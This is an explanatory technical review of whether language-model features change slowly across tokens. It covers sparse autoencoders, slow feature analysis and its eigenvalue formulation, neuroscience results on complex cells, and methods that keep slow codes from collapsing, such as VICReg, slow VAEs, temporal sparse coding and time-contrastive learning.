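# Slowness priors for language model features: what they assume, and whether the features are slow

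## Background: features read from a sequence of tokens

A slowness prior is the assumption that the features worth finding in a stream of data change little from one moment to the next. Researchers build it into feature extraction methods. The idea comes from computational neuroscience, where the stream is sensory input. Since about 2025 it has also shaped work on large language models, where the order of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes) is used in place of time.

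### One activation per token per layer

A language model gives each token of a text a vector, that is, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. No layer replaces a token's vector. Each one adds to it, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the sum, in slightly different notation, as

$$x_t^{(\ell)} = x_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + g_t^{(\ell)}$$

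where $a_t^{(\ell)}$ is the output of an attention block and $g_t^{(\ell)}$ the output of a feed-forward network. The running total $x_t^{(\ell)}$ is the *activation*, or hidden state, of the token at position $t$ in layer $\ell$. Feature extraction usually works at one chosen layer, so the layer index drops out and leaves $x_t$. A text of 500 tokens in a model with 12 layers yields 6,000 activations. Their length depends on the model. The two small open models that Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) used in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, which introduced a method with a slowness prior, have activations of 768 numbers (Pythia-160M) and 2,304 numbers (Gemma 2 2B).

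The feed-forward network processes each position separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), so information can move between tokens only through attention. An attention block contains several heads. At each position, a head assigns weights only to the current and earlier positions, gathers information from them in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the current token's vector (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The vectors at earlier positions have already gone through the same process in the layers below, so context accumulates with depth. By the middle of the network, the activation for the word "plants" in a biology text can hold information about the word itself, its place in the sentence, and the subject of the page.

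In principle, a single activation retains all of the earlier text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, for models of the usual kind, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. It also reports billions of comparisons on six models, which found no two prompts with the same activation. But the theorem shows only that the two vectors differ, possibly by very little, and the paper's algorithm for recovering whole prompts uses the activations at every position, not just the last. The theorem therefore leaves open how strongly any particular piece of the earlier text is present fifty tokens later, and whether a simple method could recover it from the activation.

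### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each typically responds to several unrelated things. The most common remedy is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer language model. Within a year, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) had trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations.

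An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation of $d$ numbers into a much longer list of $m$ feature strengths, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation:

$$f(x_t) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_t + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x_t) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero and makes the rest positive. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space. A *feature* is one of these directions together with its strength $f_j(x_t)$ at each token, and it is active at a token when its strength is above zero. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction loss $\|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2$.

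Because there are more features than dimensions, exact reconstruction would be trivial if every feature could be active at once. SAEs are therefore trained to use only a few features at each token. Early SAEs added a penalty on the total strength of the features. Gao and colleagues replaced it with the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths at each token and sets the rest to zero. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this rule so that $k$ is only an average. In a batch of $n$ activations, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest strengths, however they are distributed across tokens, and after training a fixed threshold replaces this selection. In their tests, some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80. Most of the SAEs in the experiments on slowness use BatchTopK with $k = 20$ and about 16,000 features, so on average about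 one feature in 800 is active at a token.

Sparsity has a side effect that matters for slowness. If a dictionary has one feature for a general concept and another for a special case, it saves a slot by using only the special one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, traced an example in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one that was active on "she", "her", "girl" and girls' names. In a dictionary of 1,000 features the corresponding feature fell silent on "Lily", because a separate "Lily" feature had taken over that case. Their remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the activation without help from the features outside it:

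$$\mathcal{L}(x_t) = \sum_{m' \in \mathcal{M}} \big\| x_t - \big(W^{\text{dec}}_{1:m'}\, f_{1:m'}(x_t) + b_{\text{dec}}\big) \big\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of dictionary sizes, and the subscript $1{:}m'$ means that only the first $m'$ features are used. The full loss also has a small term that revives unused features. The earliest features have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, so they tend to become general, and the later ones can specialise.

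### One feature, followed through a text

An SAE produces a strength for every feature at every token. The strengths of a single feature $j$, taken in the order of the text, form a time series $f_j(x_1), f_j(x_2), \dots, f_j(x_T)$.

Consider a short passage whose first sentence comes from Bhalla and colleagues: "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy. Leaves take in carbon dioxide. Roots bring up water." Count each word and each full stop as one token, which is a simplification, and there are 23. Now imagine two features, "plant biology" and "capitalised first word". Around the first sentence boundary their strengths might look like this (the numbers are invented):

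| Position | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token | into | energy | . | Leaves | take | in |
| "plant biology" | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| "capitalised first word" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

"Plant biology" varies in strength but stays active over the whole passage. "Capitalised first word" is active only at positions 1, 13 and 19, so it switches on or off five times in 23 tokens. Both features describe the text correctly, and an SAE could use either one to reconstruct activations.

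The word "in" at position 15 has nothing to do with plants, and the encoder receives only $x_{15}$ there, without the neighbouring activations or what it computed from them. A "plant biology" feature can still be active, because attention has already copied information about the topic into $x_{15}$. A standard SAE can therefore have features that stay active over long stretches of text, although nothing in its design links one token to the next.

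### Training on shuffled tokens

Standard training doesn't link them either. Researchers run the language model over texts in their normal order, store the activations, and shuffle them before passing them to the SAE. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, shuffled activations in buckets of about a million. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which trains close relatives of SAEs on an eight-billion-parameter model, takes at most 512 random tokens from each text and mixes them in a buffer of 163,840, so that every batch includes tokens from many texts.

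*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that activations are shuffled so that a training step does not rest on highly correlated ones, and reports that shuffling proved important with texts of 2,048 tokens. This is a weak hint of slowness, because there would be little need to shuffle if activations from the same text had no more in common than activations from different texts. But the hint concerns whole activations and does not show which features they share or for how long.

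Shuffling also discards nothing that the standard objective uses, because the reconstruction loss is a sum with one term per token, and the order of the terms doesn't change the sum. BatchTopK makes tokens compete for a shared budget of active features, but the outcome depends only on which tokens are in the batch, not on their order. Shuffling the photosynthesis passage preserves how often each feature is active, which is on 23 tokens for "plant biology" and three for "capitalised first word". The loss is the same whether the 23 tokens came in one unbroken run or from 23 different documents. *Priors in Time* (2025) goes further and derives from the BatchTopK objective an implicit assumption that the codes of different tokens are independent. A method that uses order has to keep some of it, so Bhalla and colleagues shuffle pairs of adjacent tokens instead of single tokens.

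### What a prior does

Reconstruction is far from enough to determine which features an SAE finds, which leaves room for a further assumption. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having an entry for each, but would reveal nothing about the model.

The activations used for training also don't fully determine which features a realistic dictionary learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a closely aligned counterpart in the other SAE. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M, but only 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B, where each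 dictionary had 131,000 features. They attribute this to the loss having many local minima, with the starting weights determining which one training reaches.

A larger experiment makes the picture less bleak. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, again with different seeds. The average feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs, but few features were average: many came back nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never. The group that almost never came back consisted mostly of rare features tied to surface form, such as a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, and removing them did little harm to reconstruction. Taken together, these features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the SAEs seem to have been cutting up one region along different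 lines. (The two experiments differ in model, dictionary size and matching rule, so the 42% and the three quarters are not directly comparable.)

A *prior*, or inductive bias, is a preference among dictionaries that reconstruct about equally well. It can be an extra term in the loss, a constraint on the architecture, or a rule about which features may be active. Sparsity is a preference for explanations with few parts. The Matryoshka arrangement adds a preference for general features at the front of the dictionary. A slowness prior favours features that change slowly through a text, such as "plant biology", over features like "capitalised first word". Bussmann, Nabeshima and their co-authors accepted slightly worse reconstruction in return for general features with fewer holes, and a strong enough slowness prior could likewise reduce accuracy in return for smoothness. It could also lead to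 dictionaries that no random seed would have reached, so the disagreement between seeds probably understates how much a prior can change the dictionary.

To judge what a prior has bought, researchers mostly rely on three measures.

- The *fraction of variance explained* is one minus the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the average.
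- *Sparse probing* picks the $k$ features whose mean strengths differ most between texts with and without some labelled property, such as a topic, and reports how accurately a simple classifier detects the property from those features alone.
- The *automated interpretability score* has a language model describe a feature from passages that activate it, and then reports how well a model with only that description can predict which other passages do.

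Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected these and other tests in *SAEBench*, now the standard suite, partly because good reconstruction at a given sparsity had proved a poor predictor of other qualities. None of the three evaluates how a feature changes from one token to the next, so work on slowness also needs its own measures.

Small differences on these tests deserve little weight. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one fixed SAE five times with different random seeds. Judging by the spread, a gap between two single scores means little unless it is at least about 0.016 on automated interpretability, or 0.035 on probing with one feature. He also compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, and most of the measures depended more on the training seed and the moment of measurement than on that setting. SAEs with and without a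 slowness prior can be just as closely related.

The case for slowness priors depends on whether language model features are slow and, if only some are, which ones and over how many tokens. It also depends on how assuming slowness affects the dictionary a method produces, including which features become more prominent and which become less so.

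## Slow feature analysis and the slowness principle

The slowness principle is based on the observation that the objects around us change over seconds, while a single retinal receptor's response can change with every small eye movement. Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, reason that a slowly varying function of the receptor responses is likely to reflect the objects and to be insensitive to shifts, rotations and zooms of the image.

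If a cause is slow, a function that recovers it will be slow too. The slowness principle relies on the converse, that a slow function recovers a cause. This does not follow, so the principle is an assumption about the data and can fail.

Berkes and Wiskott credit Geoffrey Hinton with an early description of the idea in 1989, and Peter Földiák and Graeme Mitchison with early models in 1991. Földiák wanted to explain complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge of a certain orientation regardless of its exact position. According to *Kernel-Based Extraction of Slow Features*, he used a Hebbian trace rule. A Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when both its ends are active together. The trace version replaces the output's current activity with a running average of its recent activity, so the same output learns to respond to an edge at one position and to that edge a moment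 later at the next position. Mitchison's rule instead weakened a connection when its input and the output changed together.

Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, presented a method that solves the problem exactly instead of approaching a solution gradually. They stacked several copies of slow feature analysis (SFA) into a simple model of the visual system and trained it on one-dimensional objects. Depending only on the training stimulus, the same network could learn to ignore position, size, rotation, contrast or, to a lesser degree, illumination. It generalised well to new objects after training on only a few, though it performed worse when it had to learn several invariances at once.

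### The optimisation problem

SFA takes an input signal $x_t$ with many components and looks for functions $g_1, g_2, \dots$ whose outputs $y_{j,t} = g_j(x_t)$ change as little as possible. For data in discrete steps, the quantity to minimise is the mean squared step

$$\Delta(y_j) = \big\langle (y_{j,t+1} - y_{j,t})^2 \big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over time. (In continuous time the squared derivative takes the place of the squared step.) The outputs have to satisfy three constraints:

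$$\langle y_j \rangle = 0, \qquad \langle y_j^2 \rangle = 1, \qquad \langle y_i\, y_j \rangle = 0 \ \text{ for all } i < j$$

Zero mean is mostly a convenience that keeps the other two conditions simple, but unit variance needs it to exclude constant outputs. Without it, an output stuck at 1 would satisfy $\langle y^2 \rangle = 1$. Unit variance also prevents an output from scoring as slower just because it has been scaled down. Multiplying an output by 0.1 makes its mean squared step a hundred times smaller but leaves its information unchanged. Berkes and Wiskott note that one could drop the unit-variance constraint and divide $\Delta$ by the variance instead. Decorrelation prevents all the outputs from being copies of the slowest one. It also orders them, because each output is the slowest signal that is uncorrelated with all those before it.

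The method also requires each output to depend only on the input at the current moment, so it cannot produce slowness by averaging over time. Averaging would make almost anything slow. For example, pure noise with unit variance has a mean squared step of 2. If each value is replaced by the average of the last 20 and the result is rescaled to unit variance, the mean squared step falls to 0.1, because successive averages share 19 of their 20 values. The result is slow even though the noise has no slow underlying cause. Berkes and Wiskott argue that without averaging, slow outputs can arise only where the input has slow underlying causes.

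That holds only if the functions $g_j$ come from a limited set. Wiskott (2003), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, worked out which outputs would be optimal if no input constrained them. Over a recording of length $D$ they are cosine waves,

$$y_j(t) = \sqrt{2}\,\cos(j\pi t / D)$$

so the slowest makes half an oscillation during the recording, the next a full one, then one and a half. These waves satisfy all the constraints. They carry no information about the input except when it occurred. A set of functions flexible enough to assign any output to any input would return them for every recording in which no input occurs twice.

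### From constraints to eigenvalues

SFA usually searches only polynomials of degree 2. It first appends the squares of all components and the products of all pairs to the input, so that 3 components become 9, and then searches only weighted sums of these components.

The classical model of a complex cell shows why products help. Two filters with the same orientation respond to a drifting pattern of stripes, one as the sine of the pattern's position and the other as the cosine. Both responses oscillate as the stripes move, and so does any weighted sum of them, but the sum of their squares stays constant because $\sin^2 + \cos^2 = 1$.

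The next step is whitening, which rotates and rescales the expanded signals into new signals $z_t$ that are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Kompella, Luciw and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Incremental Slow Feature Analysis*, explain that without whitening a direction could appear slow just because it has little variance. For example, recording a fast source at a tenth of its size would reduce its mean squared step from 2.0 to 0.02. After whitening, the outputs meet the constraints of unit variance and zero correlation whenever the weight vectors $w$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other.

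What remains is to minimise

$$\Delta(w^\top z) = w^\top C\, w, \qquad C = \big\langle (z_{t+1}-z_t)(z_{t+1}-z_t)^\top \big\rangle$$

over vectors of length one. The minimum is the eigenvector of $C$ with the smallest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is the output's mean squared step. The eigenvector with the next smallest eigenvalue gives the next output, and so on. In effect SFA runs principal component analysis twice, once on the signals to whiten them and once on their steps, and the second time it keeps the components that the usual analysis would throw away.

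SFA solves an eigenvalue problem, which has no local minima, so two runs on the same data agree apart from arbitrary signs. An SAE's dictionary, by contrast, depends on the random seed. SFA runs can differ, however, if several outputs are equally slow. Wiskott shows that any rotation among those outputs is equally good, and slowness doesn't determine which rotation matches the causes.

### Two mixed sources

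A small example shows the eigenvalues at work. Let $s$ be a slow source and $f$ a fast one, each with zero mean and unit variance. Their mean squared steps are 0.1 and 2.0, and neither the sources nor their steps are correlated with each other. Two sensors record mixtures:

$$x_1 = \frac{s+f}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{s-f}{\sqrt 2}$$

Each sensor has a variance of $(1+1)/2 = 1$, and the covariance between them is $(1-1)/2 = 0$. The recordings are already white, so ordinary principal component analysis has nothing to work with, since every direction has the same variance. The steps are different. Each sensor's mean squared step is $(0.1+2.0)/2 = 1.05$, and the mean product of their steps is $(0.1-2.0)/2 = -0.95$, which gives

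$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.05 & -0.95 \\ -0.95 & 1.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

The vector $(1,1)/\sqrt 2$ has eigenvalue $1.05 - 0.95 = 0.1$, and applying it to the sensors gives $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt 2 = s$. The vector $(1,-1)/\sqrt 2$ has eigenvalue $1.05 + 0.95 = 2.0$ and gives $f$. SFA recovers both sources and returns the slow one first.

The two eigenvalues have a direct reading in terms of correlation. Expanding the square for a signal of unit variance, and ignoring the ends of the recording, gives

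$$\Delta(y) = \langle y_{t+1}^2 \rangle + \langle y_t^2 \rangle - 2\langle y_{t+1}\, y_t \rangle = 2(1 - \rho_1)$$

where $\rho_1$ is the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation of the signal with itself one step later. The slow source has $\rho_1 = 0.95$. The fast one has $\rho_1 = 0$, so its value at one moment gives no linear clue to the next. The scale ends at 4, for a signal that flips its sign at every step. Minimising the mean squared step is thus the same as maximising the lag-one autocorrelation, and statisticians were doing something very similar well before 2002. Cunningham and Ghahramani (2014), in *Linear Dimensionality Reduction*, list SFA beside maximum autocorrelation factors, a method that Switzer and Green published in 1984.

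Signals that look quite different can have the same mean squared step. A source that drifts by about 0.3 at each step has a mean squared step of about 0.1. So does a source that stays at +1 or −1 and jumps to the other value once every 40 steps on average, because each jump of 2 adds 4 to the sum of squares and $4/40 = 0.1$. SFA doesn't distinguish steady drift from rare jumps when their mean squared steps are equal. The subject of a text probably behaves more like the source with rare jumps.

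### Outputs slower than the driving force

Whether a slow output is a cause can be checked only on data whose cause the experimenter controls. Konen and Koch (2009), in *How slow is slow?*, made such data with the logistic map, a one-line rule that produces a chaotic series:

$$w_{t+1} = (3.9 + 0.1\,\gamma_t)\, w_t\, (1 - w_t)$$

The driving force $\gamma_t$, which gradually changes the rule, was the average of two sine waves, one about nine times slower than the other. A single value of $w$ gives too little information to estimate $\gamma$, so the input to SFA was a window of $m$ successive values together with their squares and products. Each run had 6,000 steps.

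With 19 values in the window, the slowest output had a correlation of 0.996 with the driving force. When Konen and Koch made both sine waves four times faster, the slowest output followed the slow wave alone, with a correlation of 0.997, although that wave appears in the driving force only as the envelope of the faster oscillation.

They measure slowness by $\eta$, the number of oscillations that a pure sine wave of the same slowness would complete during the recording, so a low value means a slow signal. In one series of runs the driving force had $\eta = 127$ and its slow wave had $\eta = 19.1$. The slowest output in these runs depended on the length of the window and on how chaotic the map was:

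| Values in the window | Chaotic map | Mixed | Predictable map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 147.9 | 124.9 | 106.4 |
| 10 | 123.8 | 59.2 | 19.5 |
| 20 | 59.9 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| 30 | 22.7 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

Longer windows and more predictable data both moved the output from the full driving force towards the slow wave. Konen and Koch suggest that in a short window the slow wave looks nearly constant, and that a chaotic series loses information about its past before the wave has changed much. Another run, with a window of 30 and a slightly less predictable map, produced an output with $\eta = 13.8$, which is slower than either wave. They do not explain this result.

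The slow wave is a real part of the system, and Konen and Koch point out that one can regard it as a force that modulates the faster wave, in which case SFA has found a deeper cause. But anyone looking for $\gamma$ itself would have gotten a different signal, and couldn't have told this from its slowness.

When the slowest output matched the slow wave, the fast wave usually appeared only around the fifth or tenth output. The outputs in between were about as slow as the slow wave and uncorrelated with it. They were probably functions of the slow wave, since the square of a slow signal is still fairly slow and can be uncorrelated with the original. Decorrelation prevents exact copies but doesn't ensure that each output has a separate cause.

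All of these results used clean data. In one setting, 5% noise lowered the correlation with the slow wave from 0.999 to 0.60, although a window of 51 values raised it to 0.80. Kompella and colleagues warn of another problem, which is that SFA on a fixed batch of data encodes everything that changes slowly within that batch, including unimportant rare events.

### Complex cells in the visual cortex

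Berkes and Wiskott asked whether slowness alone could produce the properties of complex cells. They collected 250,000 frames from 36 photographs of natural scenes by shifting, rotating and zooming a 16 × 16 pixel window slightly from each frame to the next. Each input was a pair of successive frames compressed to 100 numbers, which the expansion turned into 5,150. They examined the 100 slowest functions.

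Of these, 98 responded best to an edge-like pattern and, like complex cells, were largely insensitive to small shifts of it. Some also had properties that the classical model lacks. Ten responded clearly less when the pattern grew too long, and others preferred one direction of motion. Several such properties were distributed much as they are in recordings from real neurons, though a function responded to a narrower range of stripe widths than a neuron in the cortex does.

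The control experiments limit what one can conclude from the match. Shifting the window was enough to produce functions like complex cells, while rotation alone or zoom alone produced patterns not found in the visual cortex. When Berkes and Wiskott replaced the photographs with random noise that had the same average mix of coarse and fine detail, the results hardly changed. The slow functions therefore depended on how the images moved and on their simplest statistics, and very little on what the images showed. This supports the claim that slowness finds functions that ignore the common transformations in the data, but it isn't evidence that such functions represent objects, because the noise images contained none.

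In *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning*, Lies, Häfner and Bethge (2014) object that earlier work had looked only at the slowest filters, most of which respond to coarse detail. They learned complete sets of filters by two methods that were identical except that one maximised slowness and the other sparseness. Maximising slowness produced waves that stretched across the entire image patch, while maximising sparseness produced small, localised filters, which are closer to real complex cells.

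Their explanation is general enough to apply outside vision. A neuron that responds to a small region stops responding when the stimulus moves out of it, so slowness favours large regions. Sparseness favours selective responses, and responding only to a small region is one way to be selective.

The conflict was mild in practice. With a weighted mixture of the two objectives, Lies and colleagues obtained more than 80% of the possible gain on both at once. At that setting the filters looked much like those from sparseness alone, which may be why earlier studies that mixed the objectives had not noticed the difference. An SAE with a slowness prior also combines sparseness with slowness. If the result for images carries over, the SAE could achieve most of the possible gain on both objectives, but good features from such a model would not by themselves show that slowness had produced them.

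### What changes with text

Raising a video's frame rate makes the change between consecutive frames smaller, but text can't be sampled more finely because there is nothing between one token and the next. The difference formula still works, but its unit of time is a token, which may be a long word, a fragment of one, or a comma. How slow a feature appears therefore depends partly on how the model's tokeniser splits the text.

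Text often changes abruptly. A new sentence can bring a new subject, and because SFA squares the change at each step, a few large jumps get a lot of weight. Berkes and Wiskott trained on about 2,500 separate sequences of 100 frames, so Kompella and colleagues' claim that ordinary SFA cannot learn from separate episodes, because of the discontinuities between them, seems too strong. Leaving out the steps that cross from one sequence to the next avoids the problem, and this also works between documents. It is less suitable for sentence boundaries within a document, where the jump may be a real change of subject.

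The safeguard against averaging is also weaker in language models. A function of the activation $x_t$ uses only the current position, as SFA requires, but an attention head that spreads its weights evenly over the preceding tokens adds something close to a running average to $x_t$. A feature could therefore be slow because the model has averaged many fast signals. Such an average may still be useful to the model, but its slowness is weaker evidence of a slow cause in the text than the slowness of a feature computed from a camera image would be of a slow cause in the scene. A closer comparison may be Konen and Koch's longer windows, which favoured the slower component.

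The size of language model activations is a practical obstacle to quadratic SFA, which adds all squares and products of the inputs. In Pythia-160M, an activation has 768 numbers, so the expanded version has 296,064 components, and their covariance matrix has almost 90 billion entries. Linear SFA takes little compute, but its outputs must be uncorrelated, so it can return at most 768 of them. SAEs have far more features, which can be correlated with each other.

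The constraints on mean and variance fit SAE features no better. The features' strengths are never negative and are zero on most tokens, so their means are above zero, and their variances differ widely. Suppose a token-local feature is active with strength 1 at single, isolated tokens, once in every 800, and another feature is active with strength 1 on half of all tokens, in runs of 100. The token-local feature steps up once and down once every 800 tokens, so its mean squared step is $2/800 = 0.0025$. The feature with long runs does so every 200 tokens, so its mean squared step is $2/200 = 0.01$. By this measure the token-local feature is four times slower, but only because it is rarely active. Dividing by the variance reverses the order, giving about 2.0 for the token-local feature and 0.04 for the one with long runs.

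A training penalty on raw steps would thus favor rare or weak features. At the extreme, it would favor a code that never changes, which SFA prevents by requiring unit variance. An SAE's reconstruction loss only partly prevents this, so slowness priors for text need another safeguard, such as a contrastive loss.

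## How a slow code is kept from becoming constant

The most direct way to train a model for slowness is to penalise change. Write $z_t$ for the code at position $t$, the vector of outputs that the model computes there. The penalty is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{slow}} = \|z_t - z_{t-1}\|^2$$

and a code that is identical at every token brings it to zero. Such a code holds no information about the text. This is collapse, which can also be partial. *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin* (2026) mentions codes that still vary, but only within a smaller subspace of the available dimensions.

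### Variance and decorrelation

SFA rules out collapse with its constraints of unit variance and zero correlation. A neural network that learns in small steps can use penalties to similar effect. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, trained image encoders to give two views of the same image similar codes, and added two terms that depend on the whole batch. The first is

$$\sum_j \max\!\big(0,\ \gamma - \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_j) + \epsilon}\,\big)$$

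where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. This term is zero as long as the standard deviation of each output $j$ stays above the threshold $\gamma$, and it grows when an output starts to flatten. The second term pushes the covariance between each pair of outputs towards zero, so that they don't all carry the same information. With successive observations in place of the two views, the result is a soft version of SFA.

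Requiring a fixed variance works as badly for SAE features here as it does in SFA. A feature active on one token in 800 needs an activation of about 28 there to reach a standard deviation of 1, and it would be active only once or twice in a batch of 1,024 tokens.

### Reconstruction

A constant code cannot reconstruct anything except the average input, so a reconstruction loss works against collapse. Struckmeier, Tiwari and Kyrki (2020), in *Autoencoding Slow Representations for Semi-supervised Data Efficient Regression*, added slowness to a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of the code, its decoder reconstructs the input from a random sample, and a further term keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian distribution. Training maximises

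$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ib}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{slow}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ measures the quality of reconstruction, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ib}}$ the distance from the Gaussian, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are weights. This is a trade-off and not a prohibition. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the constant code wins after all. At moderate weights, the slow versions did as well as the ordinary VAE or better when Struckmeier and his co-authors used the codes for regression with few labels.

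Requiring an SAE to reconstruct its input still leaves two loopholes. First, the model can lower the penalty by shrinking all feature strengths and lengthening the decoder's columns to match, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Fixing the columns' length prevents this. Second, if the penalty covers only part of the dictionary, the rest can take over the reconstruction while the penalised part stops activating. These loopholes don't make collapse inevitable. When Bhalla and colleagues tried a plain squared-difference penalty on part of an SAE, more features stayed in use than with their contrastive loss. In their design, the penalised part also had to reconstruct the activation without the rest of the dictionary.

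### Latents that rest and jump

The squared penalty also implies a view of how things change. It treats a path from 0 to 2 in twenty steps of 0.1 as far better than a single jump, since the squares add up to 0.2 in one case and 4 in the other. Video does not behave that way, according to Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*. They measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects between video frames. Most were small, and a few were very large. They therefore proposed a prior for the latents, the hidden variables that generate the data, in which each latent $i$ changes according to

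$$p(z_{t,i} \mid z_{t-1,i}) \propto \exp\!\big(-\lambda\,|z_{t,i} - z_{t-1,i}|^{\alpha}\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the typical size of a step and $\alpha$ sets the shape of the distribution. With $\alpha = 2$, the steps are Gaussian, which gives the squared penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, the gradual path and the jump have the same penalty. With $\alpha = 0.5$, which fitted the videos best, the penalty is 6.3 for the gradual path and 1.4 for the jump. A smaller exponent favours latents that usually stay still and sometimes jump, as the subject of a text probably does.

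The exponent also determines whether one can recover the true latents at all. In general one cannot, because many different sets of latents, mixed in different nonlinear ways, produce the same data. A model is *identifiable* if the data leave only trivial ambiguities. Klindt and his co-authors prove that theirs is identifiable up to the order of the latents and their signs, under these assumptions:

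- The latents are independent of each other, and at any single moment each has a standard Gaussian distribution.
- The function that turns latents into observations never maps two different sets of latents to the same observation, and it is differentiable almost everywhere.
- The learned model has the same $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ as the true one, with $\alpha < 2$, and it reproduces the distribution of pairs of successive observations exactly.

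The proof starts with a second model that fits the data equally well, so its latents must be some function of the true ones. That function has to preserve both the Gaussian distribution at one moment and the joint distribution of two successive moments. It must therefore preserve lengths and distances, which leaves only rotations and reflections. If a single latent jumps by 2, rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the jump into a change of 1.41 in each of two latents. The squared changes still sum to 4, so a Gaussian prior gives the original and rotated latents the same probability. The absolute changes sum to 2.83 instead of 2, so with $\alpha = 1$ the rotated latents are less probable. SFA, like the Gaussian prior, cannot distinguish between rotations of equally slow outputs.

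In practice the assumptions hold only roughly. Klindt and his co-authors used $\alpha = 1$ for convenience, although 0.5 fit their data better. Their method reached a mean correlation of 0.80 between learned and true latents on outlines of pedestrians filmed from a car, compared with 0.68 and 0.59 for two earlier methods. It had no advantage on simple shapes that moved like objects in real videos. A Gaussian prior did much worse than theirs, as the theory predicts. But Struckmeier and his co-authors included Klindt's prior in their comparison and found no slowness term that was consistently best. They measured performance on later tasks rather than recovery of latents, so both results can be right.

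### Classifying segments of time

One can also avoid a constant code by replacing the penalty on change with a task that a constant code fails. In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) cut a time series into segments and train a network to identify which segment a single data point came from. The classifier on top is linear, so the network's last layer $h(x_t)$ has to contain whatever separates the segments. If $h$ were constant, the classifier could only guess. After training, they discard the classifier and keep $h$.

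With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, segments of equal length lead to

$$w_\tau^\top h(x_t) + b_\tau = \log p_\tau(x_t) - \log p_1(x_t)$$

where $p_\tau$ is the distribution of the data in segment $\tau$, and $w_\tau$ and $b_\tau$ are the classifier's weights for that segment. The features therefore encode how much more likely a data point is in one segment than in another.

For example, a single Gaussian source with mean 0 could have a standard deviation of 1 in the first segment and 2 in the second. The right-hand side for the second segment is then $\tfrac{3}{8}s^2 - 0.69$, so $s = 3$ favours the second segment by about 15 to 1, and $s = 0$ favours the first by 2 to 1. To classify well, the network has to compute $s^2$.

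The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that $n$ independent sources pass through a smooth, invertible mixing function, and that each source's distribution stays constant within a segment and changes between segments. These changes must be sufficiently independent across sources, which takes at least $n+1$ segments. Under these assumptions, if the network has exactly $n$ outputs, they equal $q(s_1), \dots, q(s_n)$ up to an invertible linear transformation. The function $q$ depends on the type of source, and for Gaussian sources with changing variance it is essentially the square. Linear independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method for separating independent sources from linear mixtures, can undo the remaining transformation. For sources like the Gaussian ones, Hyvärinen and Morioka show that even each source's sign is recoverable in principle, but they warn that this may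 be very difficult to implement.

The sources in this theorem don't have to be slow. The Gaussian source can take an unrelated value at every step, as long as its variance changes from segment to segment. Time-contrastive learning finds what differs between segments, so it can't detect a source whose distribution is the same in every segment, however slowly that source moves.

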